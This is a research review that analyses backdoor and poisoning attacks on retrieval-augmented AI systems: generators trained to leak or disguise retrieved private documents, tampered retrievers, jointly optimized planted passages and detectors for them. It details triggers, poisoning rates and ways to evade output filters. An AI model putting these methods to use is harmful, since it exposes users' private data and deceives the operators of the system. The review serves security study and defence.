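A clinic's assistant might normally answer a doctor's question with one sentence from a patient's file, but when the trigger is present, it would print the whole passage.

*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) creates this behaviour by adding poisoned examples to the generator's fine-tuning data. Each example contains several documents, a question and the trigger, and its target output is a copy of the documents. The documents vary between examples, so the model learns to copy whatever its prompt contains. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the victim's corpus or retriever, but must be able to query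 the finished system, so an assistant that only trusted employees can use is less exposed.

### Copying medical documents

Peng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for three open models. They connected each model to a medical corpus that included 23.9 million PubMed articles, then tested it on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The retriever returned three documents per question. They counted an attack as successful if the output reproduced at least one of these documents with more than 95% of its named entities intact.

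For comparison, the researchers tried three published prompt injections, which are instructions to repeat the model's context. The table gives the best injection's success rate against a fine-tuned model without a backdoor, then the backdoor's success rate. All figures are percentages.

| Generator | Attack | MedQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | best injection | 50.0 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
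| Llama-3.1-8B | backdoor | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | best injection | 54.0 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | backdoor | 98.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Gemma-2B | best injection | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2B | backdoor | 94.2 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 89.8 |

Gemma almost never followed a command to repeat its context, yet the backdoor worked on it 94.1% of the time on average. Resistance to injected commands is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In the table, the backdoor did worse than a plain command only for Llama on PubMedQA. Peng and colleagues call the attack's performance consistent and don't explain this result.

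They also argue that fine-tuning a model for a specific task makes prompt injection less effective. That holds on average for Llama, but one command's success rate against Qwen on MedMCQA rose from 24.0% to 56.0% after fine-tuning, so operators can't rely on it as a defence.

The attack on Llama still succeeded for 97.6% of MedQA questions when only 3% of the data was poisoned, the lowest level reported. The model's accuracy on clean questions ranged from 51.2% to 56.6% across poisoning levels, compared with 52.8% without poison, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

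A second version trains the model to paraphrase the documents, which makes the theft harder to notice. It succeeded for 63.6% of questions with Gemma, where success meant keeping at least 61% of the named entities. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 100 samples and set the threshold at the average for those it considered faithful. An average is a poor threshold, because many faithful samples must fall below it and some unfaithful ones may lie above it.

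The attack also worked, with an average success rate of 90.85%, when the system's owner fine-tuned the generator on both a public dataset and their own documents. The paper calls this "joint fine-tuning", but only the generator is trained.

### Leaks without the trigger

Peng and colleagues also tried the three prompt injections on the backdoored Gemma model without the trigger. The table shows the percentage of MedMCQA questions for which each injection succeeded.

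| Prompt injection | Original model | Fine-tuned without backdoor | Fine-tuned with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 18.0 |

In a test of 500 questions, these rates correspond to 5, 1 and 2 leaks from the original model and 97, 80 and 90 from the backdoored one. The paper compares the backdoored model with the original, which had not been fine-tuned. The middle column, from the main experiment, is a better control because it shows that ordinary fine-tuning did not cause the increase. The paper says that the effect appears across datasets, but its figures for this comparison cover only one model and one dataset.

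Peng and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples strengthened the model's general tendency to repeat retrieved text, but they don't test this. Another possible explanation is that the model learned the trigger imprecisely, so that any odd addition to a question partly activates the backdoor. Comparing plain questions with questions that contain a harmless but odd addition would help distinguish the two, because only the second explanation predicts that the addition would cause more leaks.

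If the habit explanation is right, an attacker who also controls retrieval has a generator that is more likely to follow planted commands. Suppose a planted passage reaches the top-k for 90% of queries and contains a command to repeat the context. If the compliance rate rises from 0.4% to 18%, the attack success rate rises from about 0.4% to 16%. This estimate assumes that a command works as well inside a passage as in a query, and 16% is still far below the success rate with the trigger. A generator that tends to repeat its context might also repeat a planted falsehood or web link without any command. The habit would help less when the attacker wants an output that isn't in the passage, such as a refusal to answer.

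An attacker who controls retrieval could also choose which documents leak. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, one attack trains the retriever to keep returning a chosen document already in the corpus. However, the attacker has to know the document to train for it, and someone who already has a private document has little reason to steal it.

### RAGLeak's disguised output

A filter can catch copied documents by comparing the output with the passages the retriever returned. RAGLeak, the attack by Chen and colleagues, evades such a filter by training the generator to write the passages in a scrambled but reversible form. The attacker then restores the text with another language model, which can correct small mistakes in the scrambling.

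The attacker in RAGLeak supplies the generator and controls all of its training, whereas Peng and colleagues' attacker only contributes some of the data. RAGLeak poisons 40% of the training examples by default, eight times the share in the earlier study. Scrambling is probably harder to learn than copying, which may explain the higher share. The attacker needs control of the training because so many strange examples would be difficult to slip into someone else's dataset. A supplier who publishes only the finished model doesn't have to show anyone the data.

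Chen and colleagues reduce the computing power the attack needs by using small models and training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. Public hubs already offer adapters made for retrieval systems, including some from IBM, so a victim might well install one.

The main experiments use three models with about three billion parameters each, and collections of medical dialogues, Enron emails and Python code. An attack succeeds if the recovered text scores above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share in the same order. The table gives success rates in percent.

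| Generator | Medical dialogue | Email | Code | Code, without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 73 | 87 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 61 | 88 | 43 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91 | 58 | 86 | 40 |

The clean models scored 0% or 1% on the medical dialogues and emails, but at least 40% on code. Programs that do similar things look alike, so a clean model's answer often resembles the retrieved code closely enough to count as a leak. Relative to this baseline, the backdoor raised the code score by about 45 points.

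RAGLeak succeeded least often on emails, but the disguise doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Chen and colleagues trained the same models to copy text openly, success on the emails was still only 63% to 72%. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the disguise lowered the success rate only slightly, from 85% for open copying to 82% for RAGLeak.

In one example, a question about the dates of a golf tournament exposed an unrelated email containing addresses and telephone numbers. The recovered text is not always accurate. In a medical example, "twice daily" was recovered as "three daily", and several names in the email were misspelled. Text can contain many such errors and still have a ROUGE-L score above 0.5.

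The backdoor barely changed performance on clean queries. For medical dialogues and emails, the answers' similarity to reference answers changed by at most 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the equivalent score for code changed by at most 0.03. Adding the trigger to a query left the three retrieved documents unchanged in 80% to 86% of cases, so the leak comes from the generator. But the default trigger is a symbol that people use in everyday messages, and an ordinary user who typed it would receive a page of scrambled text and might report it.

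### After further fine-tuning

A victim may fine-tune a downloaded model on clean data before using it. When Chen and colleagues did this, the attack still succeeded for 89% to 100% of medical queries and for 54% to 86% of queries about email and code. But for Qwen on code, fine-tuning lowered the recovered text's ROUGE-L score from 0.87 to 0.60. The clean model scores 0.46, so fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the similarity that the backdoor had added.

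The attack worked on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It was about as effective on Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026, as on the 2024 version. The experiments didn't include larger models, so they don't show whether the most capable current systems would learn the behaviour as easily or keep it as long.

### A tampered generator with planted passages

Peng and colleagues' attack and RAGLeak both leave the corpus unchanged. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024; not the PR-Attack team) combines a tampered generator with planted passages. The generators make decisions for self-driving cars and household robots. The attacker trains the generator to make a dangerous decision when a retrieved passage contains a certain rare word, then plants passages that contain the word and describe a particular scene. When a car encounters a similar scene, the retriever finds a planted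 passage, and the word in it activates the backdoor.

When the generator is backdoored, the planted passages can be entirely accurate, because the harmful behaviour is in the generator's weights and a passage only has to contain the word that activates it. By contrast, Phantom's passage has to contain an instruction and PoisonedRAG's has to contain a false claim, and a careful reader could notice either.

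The retriever is ordinary, which can greatly limit the attack. In a driving simulator, the attacker chose a rare and very specific scene, and the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time across three generators. On nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes, the attacker chose a more common scene, and the success rate was 35.5% for all three generators. The attack succeeded every time the retriever returned a planted passage, so every failure on nuScenes was a retrieval failure. The nuScenes sample was probably small, since 35.5% matches 11 successes in 31 scenes.

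*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) trains a generator to obey any instruction marked with a trigger word, which would suit an attacker who can also plant passages. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) also give the attacker control of one of the servers that a backdoored AI agent searches. The agent sends the user's stored details to the server, and the server's replies encourage the user to reveal more. Zhang and Pei measured separately how often the backdoor activated and how often the replies reached the agent, then multiplied the two rates to estimate success over a whole conversation, so they have not shown that the complete attack works this well.

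### Is there a design that trains both models?

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no work that trains a retriever and a generator to respond to the same trigger. The searches did not cover the wider web, systems that also handle images, or attacks that poison the training of a complete retrieval system, so such a design may exist. Searching for the word "joint" does not help, because *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), for example, uses it for TrojanRAG, which trains only a retriever.

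The gap may exist partly because the attacker would need to control two components that people usually get from different places. A developer might download an embedding model from one publisher and use a language model from another, often through an API. If one developer in a hundred installed the tampered retriever, one in a hundred installed the tampered generator, and the choices were independent, one in ten thousand would have both. Replacing either model could also break the attack.

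A supplier who sold a complete retrieval system would avoid this problem, as would an attacker who persuaded victims that two models worked especially well together. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) is a partial precedent. It describes adapters that each seem safe when tested alone but make a model comply with harmful requests once merged. However, those adapters all modify the same language model, and merging them activates the behaviour without any trigger in the query.

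An attacker might also reach both models through a single poisoned dataset, because some developers train the retriever and generator together. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training* (2025) does this, for honest purposes, in a system that writes checks for software tests. In simplified notation, it maximises

$$P(y\mid q)=\sum_{j} P_{\phi}(D_j\mid q)\;P_{\theta}(y\mid q,D_j)$$

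where $\phi$ stands for the retriever's weights and $\theta$ for the generator's. The first factor is the probability of retrieving passage $D_j$, and the second is the probability that the generator then produces the output $y$.

Suppose a poisoned example pairs a triggered query with the target output, and the retriever gives passages A and B a probability of 0.5 each. If the generator produces the target output with probability 0.9 given passage A and 0.1 given passage B, the overall probability of the target output is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Passage A accounts for 90% of that, so training makes the retriever favour A when the trigger is present. The same example trains the generator to produce the target output, so both models learn the backdoor.

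But the generator might learn to produce the target output from the trigger alone. If the target output had a probability of 0.9 with either passage, training would not push the retriever to prefer one. The poisoned data would then create a backdoor only in the generator. Which outcome is more likely probably depends on how quickly each model learns, and an experiment would have to measure the two models separately to find out.

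## What does attacking both steps gain over attacking one?

The attack success rate is a retrieval rate multiplied by a compliance rate, so an attacker who raises both will usually do better than one who raises only one of them. This would hold even if separate attackers targeted the two steps independently. Testing whether coordination adds any further gain requires comparing at least four systems.

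Suppose an attacker wants the shop's help page to tell customers that the shop accepts no returns. The planted text might be a customer's complaint about one refused return, or a passage written to steer the generator towards the false answer. The retriever might be an ordinary one, or one trained to return the planted text when the trigger appears. With invented rates, the four combinations look like this:

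| Retrieval | Planted text | Retrieval rate | Compliance rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | plain | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| manipulated | plain | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| ordinary | steering | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| manipulated | steering | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Manipulating retrieval alone adds 14 percentage points and steering text alone adds 5, but the two together add 54. It is tempting to credit the other 35 points to teamwork. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the retrieval rates before and after manipulation, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the compliance rates with plain and steering text. The surplus is then

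$$(r_1c_1-r_0c_0)-(r_1c_0-r_0c_0)-(r_0c_1-r_0c_0)=(r_1-r_0)(c_1-c_0)$$

which here is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. It is positive whenever both rates rise, so any attack that improves both steps will show such a surplus. Multiplication is a better benchmark. Manipulated retrieval makes success 8 times as likely and steering text makes it 3.5 times as likely, and 2% × 8 × 3.5 is 56%.

Coordinating the two attacks helps if measured success exceeds the product of the two steps' separate success rates, or if fitting one attack separately would weaken the other. Suppose the planted passage is retrieved 80% of the time and its steering text works in 70% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 56% of the time overall. If the steering text shifts the passage's vector and retrieval falls to 60%, overall success drops to 42%. An attacker who chose the wording with both steps in mind could recover up to 14 points.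 To detect this gain, researchers also need to test a system in which the attacker has targeted both steps but fitted each attack separately.

The benchmark is also hard to measure. The two rates must come from the systems with only one manipulation, because in the combined system their product equals the success rate by definition. But ordinary retrieval rarely delivers the steering text to the generator. In 100 triggered queries, the text would arrive 10 times and succeed in 7 of those cases. A 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%, so the predicted success of the combined attack could range from 28% to 75%.

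Researchers could get a more reliable figure by inserting the passage into the prompt by hand, but they would have to choose its position in the list. Clop and Teglia found that generators followed an instruction more often when it ranked higher. A retriever backdoor that ranks the planted passage first could therefore raise the success rate above the product of the two steps' separate rates, without coordination between the two attacks.

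### Planted passages without steering text

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) measured what a backdoored retriever does with planted text that isn't meant to steer a generator. The trigger is a grammatical mistake in the query. The researchers added mistakes like those in student essays to both the query and its correct passage in 20% of the retriever's training pairs. Each query still has its correct passage, so someone who checked the data would find bad grammar but no wrong matches. The retriever learns to match queries that have mistakes with passages that have mistakes.

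The attacker then plants passages that contain mistakes. In the main tests, these were 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages with errors added, making up 0.048% of a corpus of 21 million. The experiments included no generator, so Long and colleagues use "attack success" to mean a retrieval rate. The table gives the percentage of queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top results, with DPR as the retriever.

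| Question set | Clean retriever, correct queries, top 5 | Backdoored, correct queries, top 5 | Backdoored, queries with mistakes, top 5 | Backdoored, queries with mistakes, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.53 | 18.92 | 46.04 |
| WebQuestions | 0.05 | 0.30 | 12.50 | 35.29 |
| CuratedTREC | 0.14 | 0.43 | 8.79 | 31.12 |
| TriviaQA | 0.11 | 0.79 | 41.89 | 73.49 |
| SQuAD | 0.20 | 1.46 | 52.22 | 74.02 |

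The backdoor clearly responds to mistakes, but the table doesn't include results for a clean retriever given queries with mistakes. A clean retriever might also place such queries somewhat closer to passages with mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the 18.92% on Natural Questions comes from the backdoor training. The missing comparison also makes the damage to ordinary retrieval hard to measure. On Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever found a correct passage in its top five for 67% of queries without mistakes and 48% of queries with them, but some of that drop would probably occur without a backdoor.

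The attacker supplies only data, so the attack depends heavily on how the victim trains the retriever. If the wrong passages for contrastive training come from the same batch of examples, some of them also contain planted mistakes, and pushing the query away from them partly undoes the link the attacker wants. The top-five retrieval rate on WebQuestions was 3.45% when the victim used only these passages. It rose to 59.94% when the victim used only "hard" wrong passages, which resemble the query and mostly come from clean data. However, the attack was then much less stealthy, because the retriever also returned a planted passage for 14.47% of correct queries.

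Long and colleagues considered search engines as well as language models. If a planted passage is spam or hate speech, the attack succeeds once a person sees it in the search results. In a retrieval-augmented system, the generator still has to act on the passage. Even if it complied 70% of the time, the top-five retrieval rate on Natural Questions would give an attack success rate of only 13%. Compliance would be far lower for random Wikipedia passages with bad grammar, because nothing in them would lead the generator to a particular answer.

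### A tampered retriever and an unchanged corpus

*Backdoor in the Loop*, from September 2026, describes an attack that needs no planted text. The attacker publishes a tampered retriever, and the victim uses it to search a corpus that the attacker can't change. The victim's generator is a search agent, based on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that decides after each round whether to search again or answer. In every round, the retriever receives the user's original question along with the agent's latest query, so it always sees a trigger placed in the question.

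The first of three attacks trains the retriever to return the least relevant passages for triggered queries. The researchers trained two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total), then tested them on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They scored the agent's answers with F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. F1 was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower with the trigger than without it, depending on the trigger, retriever and dataset. On clean questions, the backdoored retrievers scored within two points of the originals.

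Inserting a stray word into a question might make retrieval worse even without a backdoor, and the main test doesn't check this because it doesn't run the original retrievers on triggered questions. A smaller test compares the original and backdoored retrievers on unmodified questions that already contain a trigger word. F1 was 31 to 35 points lower with the backdoored retrievers on HotpotQA and 14 to 16 points lower on TriviaQA, so the backdoor causes most of the damage. The test also shows that ordinary users can activate the backdoor by accident.

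The second attack aims to make the retriever keep returning one chosen document already in the corpus, in this case an article about a cathedral in Pavia, Italy. With the trigger, the article appeared in the top three in every search round for at least 99.8% of questions and ranked first in over 99.7% of rounds. Without the trigger, it appeared at some point for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions. Triggered queries also made the agent search for about one extra round, although the researchers hadn't trained for that.

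The third attack trains the retriever to keep the agent searching. It uses a model that estimates how strongly a passage is associated with the agent's decision to stop, and teaches the retriever to favour passages with low estimates when the trigger is present. At the highest of three intensities, the number of search rounds rose by 78% on HotpotQA and 88% on TriviaQA. The amount of text the agent had to process rose by 81% and 87%, and the time to finish by 80% and 126%. A company that pays for each unit of text its agent reads would notice the higher bill, perhaps before it noticed a problem with the answers.

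Some of that extra searching probably happens simply because the agent keeps receiving useless evidence. The cathedral attack lengthened searches by 35% to 39% on HotpotQA and by 58% to 59% on TriviaQA. Training against stopping lengthened them further, though the tests may have allowed different numbers of rounds.

### Spoiling an answer and choosing one

The attack in the cathedral experiment almost always succeeds at retrieval, but it doesn't make the agent give any particular answer. When a question is about a film director, the agent can ignore an article about a cathedral, find better evidence in a later round, or answer from what it learned in training.

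In the earlier formula for attack success, $rc+(1-r)b$, raising the retrieval rate $r$ helps only if the compliance rate $c$ exceeds the background rate $b$. An irrelevant document leaves the generator as likely to give the target output as before, so $c=b$, and success stays at $b$ even if retrieval rises from 10% to 100%. Steering text raises $c$ above $b$, so retrieving it more often increases success.

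Spoiling an answer follows a different sum. Let $a_1$ be the agent's score when it has the evidence, $a_0$ its score without, and $s$ the share of queries for which the backdoor keeps the evidence out. The loss is

$$s\,(a_1-a_0)$$

The attacker doesn't need a document that supports a false claim, because any irrelevant document can displace the evidence from the retrieved results. With the E5 retriever and one of the triggers, the score on HotpotQA fell from 54 to 26. If the backdoor kept the evidence out every time, 26 is roughly the agent's score without that evidence.

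This reading also fits the similar results of the first two attacks. With the trigger, F1 was between 24.7 and 28.1 on HotpotQA and between 46.3 and 52.4 on TriviaQA, whether the retriever returned assorted poor passages or the same cathedral article. The article fills only one of the three places, but the other two passages are probably irrelevant too, because the query's vector is close to the article's. TriviaQA scores stay higher, perhaps because a language model remembers many trivia answers, whereas HotpotQA questions need facts from several documents and the model can fail when one is missing.

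An attacker can get a chosen output without changing the corpus if it already contains suitable text. For example, a retriever that ranked a shop's worst genuine reviews first could make the shop sound terrible. This is probably why BiasRAG's tampered encoder still worked without its planted documents.

### Fitting one passage to two models

*Joint-GCG* (AAAI 2026) most directly tests whether coordinating the attacks on both steps helps. It doesn't modify either model. Instead, it optimizes a short string at the start of a planted passage so that the retriever returns the passage and the generator gives a chosen false answer. In the main tests, the attack targets questions chosen in advance and has no trigger, so the results are about poisoning and apply to backdoors only by analogy.

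The search starts from a meaningless string and repeatedly tries replacements for parts of it. It keeps the version with the lowest value of

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,I\,L_{\mathrm{gen}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{ret}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is the negative cosine similarity between the passage and the question. $L_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is low when the generator is likely to give the false answer from the retrieved passages, and $I$ is 1 if the planted passage is among them and 0 otherwise.

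The weight $\alpha$ decides how much retrieval counts. It depends on the planted passage's lead over the best harmless passage, measured in units of the average gap between neighbouring results. If that lead is $P$, then

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{P}}$$

Retrieval gets a weight of 0.12 when the passage is two gaps ahead and 0.88 when it is two gaps behind, so the search puts more weight on whichever step needs more improvement. The extended version of *Joint-GCG* reverses this weighting, which would make the search put the most weight on retrieval when retrieval was already safe.

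As written, the loss can favor a passage that isn't retrieved over one that is, because $L_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is never negative and only retrieved passages incur it. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a retrieved passage with a similarity of 0.8 and a generation loss of 2 scores 0.6, while an unretrieved one with a similarity of 0.7 scores −0.35, the better score, since the loss is minimized. The attack's retrieval rates are close to 100%, so the software presumably handles this case in some other way.

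The retriever's and generator's gradients can't be added directly because the two models split text into tokens from different vocabularies. Each gradient estimates how much each token in its model's vocabulary would help the attack at each position, so the two gradients have different shapes. *Joint-GCG* learns a mapping between the vocabularies from the tokens they share, then uses it to express the retriever's gradient in the generator's vocabulary.

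The two models' token boundaries still don't match. One model may treat "returning" as a single token while the other splits it into "return" and "ing". The method therefore spreads the retriever's signal over individual characters, then averages it within each of the generator's tokens. The mapping takes about two hours to learn on one graphics card, and the attacker can reuse it for the same pair of models.

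### Joint fitting against separate fitting

The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with one planted passage per question and five retrieved passages. The comparison includes an attack fitted only to the generator, as well as LIAR, an earlier attack by Tan and colleagues that alternates between fitting one part of the string to the retriever and another to the generator. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

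| Retriever and dataset | No fitting | Generator only | Both, separately | Both, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 50.0 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 95.2 |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 42.0 | 71.0 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 59.5 | 93.7 | 95.0 | 98.2 |
| BGE, MS MARCO | 29.0 | 67.5 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| BGE, Natural Questions | 35.0 | 95.0 | 91.2 | 95.4 |
| BGE, HotpotQA | 46.0 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 99.0 |
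| Average | 43.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 95.1 |

All four versions start from a copy of the question and a passage supporting the false answer, as in PoisonedRAG, so even the version in the first column attacks both steps. The table measures what further fitting adds.

The gain of up to 25% reported in the abstract is relative to fitting to the generator alone. Joint fitting gains at most 9 points over separate fitting, and 3.7 on average. In cases where the planted passage nearly always reached the top five anyway, such as BGE on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, fitting to the retriever could help little, and separate fitting did worse than fitting to the generator alone.

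Separate fitting was also at a disadvantage because each method got 64 search steps, and LIAR, which fits the two parts separately, spent half of its steps on the retriever. In the extended version, LIAR got 128 steps with Contriever, so both methods spent the same number of steps on the generator. LIAR's average success rate rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, compared with about 95.5% for joint fitting, and LIAR beat joint fitting by two percentage points on Natural Questions with Llama-3. Joint fitting therefore mostly saves time, and an attacker could get nearly the same result by running separate fitting for longer.

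The published rates also allow a rough version of the multiplication test. With Contriever and Llama-3 on Natural Questions, the passage fitted only to the generator reached the top five for 72% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 72%, so the generator complied almost every time it received the passage. LIAR's retrieval rate was 93%. Multiplying that by the near-100% compliance rate predicts 93% success, and joint fitting achieved 92%. Across all twelve combinations of retriever, dataset and generator, the predicted success rates average 95.2% and the joint attack's measured rates average 95.1%.

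The match is very close, though LIAR's retrieval rate only stands in for that of a passage fitted to the retriever alone, which *Joint-GCG* doesn't test. The match suggests that joint fitting achieves the full product of two high rates, but no more. LIAR fell short of the product with 64 steps, so coordination appears to prevent some loss.

The evidence that fitting to the generator damages retrieval is weaker. On MS MARCO, the only dataset with retrieval rates from before any fitting, the rate fell from 98% to about 96% with Contriever but rose from 70% to about 74% with BGE. The 72% rate on Natural Questions may be low because fitting damaged retrieval, or it may have been that low before fitting.

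### Which part of the coordination helps?

Combining the gradients improves the attack only slightly. When the search did not combine them but still used the retrieval loss to choose among candidate strings, success fell by an average of 1.1 points over six tests with Contriever. The paper reports this drop as 2%. Success fell by 3.3 points when the search combined the gradients but did not use the retrieval loss to choose candidates.

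The clearest example is Natural Questions with Llama-3, where fitting to the generator alone succeeded 72% of the time. Checking each candidate's retrieval score raised this to 91%, and adding the combined gradients raised it to 92%. A simpler way of translating the gradients reached only 81%, less than the 91% reached without any translation. Most of the gain seems to come from checking that the retriever will still return the edited passage.

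Knowing what else the retriever returns helped far more. The search normally uses the real top five passages, on the assumption that many systems show users their sources. With invented passages instead, success on MS MARCO with Contriever fell from 94% to 62% for Llama-3 and from 96% to 58% for Qwen2. Without any fitting, the rates were 51% and 49%. The planted passage still reached the top five every time, so the entire drop came from the models complying less often. The search had apparently fitted the string to the surrounding passages, and the string worked much less well beside other text.

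The extended version also has a small test with triggers, in which one passage must make Llama-3 refuse any question containing a chosen word. Joint fitting beat Phantom by 8 points for each of three triggers, scoring 88% to 96% compared with Phantom's 80% to 88%. The test used 25 questions per trigger and a single run, so 8 points is a difference of two questions. The results cover only triggered questions, so they don't show whether the passage also affects questions without the trigger.

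### Missing comparisons

Most of the other studies lack at least one system that the four-way comparison needs. TrojanRAG did not test its planted passages with an unaltered retriever. Li and colleagues measured VenomRACG's gains over two rival retriever backdoors but did not test the same insecure code with a clean retriever. Clop and Teglia tested both an ordinary and a backdoored retriever, but they used different planted text with each and had no version without instructions. For a web link, that version would succeed 0% of the time with either retriever, so ratios of success rates would be meaningless and only the separate rates would help.

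Zou and colleagues come closer to measuring the gain from attacking both steps, since they tested each half of PoisonedRAG's passages alone. Bagwe and colleagues likewise tested BiasRAG's tampered encoder and planted documents separately. Either one alone achieved most of the full attack's success, so for bias the two seem to be substitutes more than complements.

There might be a real interaction between the retriever and generator attacks if the generator obeyed injected commands more readily. Peng and colleagues backdoored a generator like this, but they planted no passages, so they did not test the combination.

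### The price of the second step

An attack on both steps needs more access than an attack on one. Fitting the two models jointly requires the weights of both, or close copies, and access to the passages the retriever returns for each question. Some retriever backdoors also need planted text, which can be difficult to insert. *Backdoor in the Loop* gives the example of an outsider who can download the same scientific papers or technical manuals as the victim but can't edit the victim's copy.

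It also leaves more to find. According to *InceptionRAG* (2026), attacks that put the whole false answer in one document and tie it to the query leave traces such as statistical outliers and contradictions with the surrounding passages. A tampered retriever adds a second object for someone to examine. Suppose there is a probability $d$ that the operator notices the tampered retriever and shuts down the entire attack. Adding it to the planted text then pays only if

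$$\frac{\text{success with both}}{\text{success with text alone}}>\frac{1}{1-d}$$

With $d$ at 30%, success has to rise by a factor of at least 1.43. In Clop and Teglia's tests on NFCorpus with Llama-3, the backdoored retriever raised success by a factor of 2.6 on nutrition questions but made no difference on Alzheimer's questions, where it would have added only risk.

A passage fitted to both a retriever and a generator also depends on the target system keeping both models. On MS MARCO with BGE as the retriever, jointly fitted passages succeeded 87% of the time on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2 when used on the generator they were fitted to. Passages fitted to the other generator succeeded 41% of the time on each, compared with 31% on Llama-3 and 27% on Qwen2 without fitting. Changing the generator removed about four fifths of the gain. On GPT-4o, fitting added 2 percentage points. Changing the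 retriever weakened the attack less, with 87% to 96% of passages still reaching the top five when the generator was Llama-3. But passages fitted only to the generator did about equally well (84% to 97%), probably because all the passages contain a copy of the question.

An attacker with write access can use a cruder method and plant more text. PoisonedRAG's simplest version plants five passages per question without access to either model's weights, and it does about as well as one jointly fitted passage. An attacker who can plant five passages unnoticed therefore gains very little from access to the weights.

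## What detects or blocks these attacks?

A joint attack has to succeed at both retrieval and generation, so a defender can stop it at either step. If an attack succeeds for 56% of triggered queries, a filter that halves the retrieval rate reduces this to 28%, and a check on the generator that also halves the compliance rate lowers the success rate to 14%.

Some attacks can be stopped at fewer points than others. An attacker who only wants to spoil answers doesn't need the generator to comply with anything, so the defence has to act on the retriever or its results. Filtering out planted passages doesn't stop RAGLeak, because it doesn't plant any.

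Most published defences address planted passages in systems whose retriever has no backdoor. The evidence on retrievers with a trained backdoor comes mainly from two studies, *Backdoor in the Loop* and the work on VenomRACG by Li and colleagues. Both focus on detectors and repairs for the retriever or its data.

### Testing a retriever before deployment

Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for unusual clusters of embeddings before connecting a package like TrojanRAG to a language model, but they did not test the idea. Their plots show triggered queries in separate clusters. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce triggered queries on purpose and has to rely on some appearing in ordinary traffic.

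A method called spectral signatures turns this kind of separation into a score. Let $e_i$ be the vector of query $i$, $\mu$ the average vector, and $v$ the direction in which the vectors vary most:

$$s_i = \big((e_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose nine ordinary queries lie at (1, 0) and one triggered query lies at (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1), and $v$ points along the line between the two points, where the vectors vary most. Each ordinary query scores 0.02 and the triggered one scores 1.62, so it stands out. Real queries also differ in subject. If those differences are larger than the trigger's effect, $v$ will point along them instead, and the triggered query may not stand out.

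Activation clustering divides the vectors into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an addition that changes the model's behaviour on many inputs. Other detectors alter a query slightly and check how the output changes.

*Backdoor in the Loop* tests seven detectors on its own backdoored retrievers, using 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue collection, 30 of which naturally contain the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered query as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing gives 50%. The table gives the average distance from 50%, so 0 means no separation and 50 means perfect separation.

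| Detector | Method | Attack that returns poor passages | Attack that returns the cathedral article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | query vectors | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Activation clustering | query vectors | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | trigger reconstruction | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| PICCOLO | trigger reconstruction | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Top-k instability | altered queries | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| STRIP | altered queries | 20.6 | 22.3 |
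| RAP | altered queries | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Five of the seven detectors separate triggered queries from clean ones well, but the measure overstates how useful they are. A distance of 46.5 points from 50% can mean that the detector rated the triggered query as more suspicious 96.5% of the time, or only 3.5% of the time. Researchers who know the trigger can tell which, but a developer who doesn't could flag the clean queries instead.

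The scores also rate individual queries rather than the retriever itself. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when few queries are triggered. If one caught 90% of the 30 triggered questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 970, 27 of its 124 alarms would be real. A pattern in those alarms might still reveal the trigger. But if the trigger is a string that no ordinary user types, the sample will contain no triggered queries to detect.

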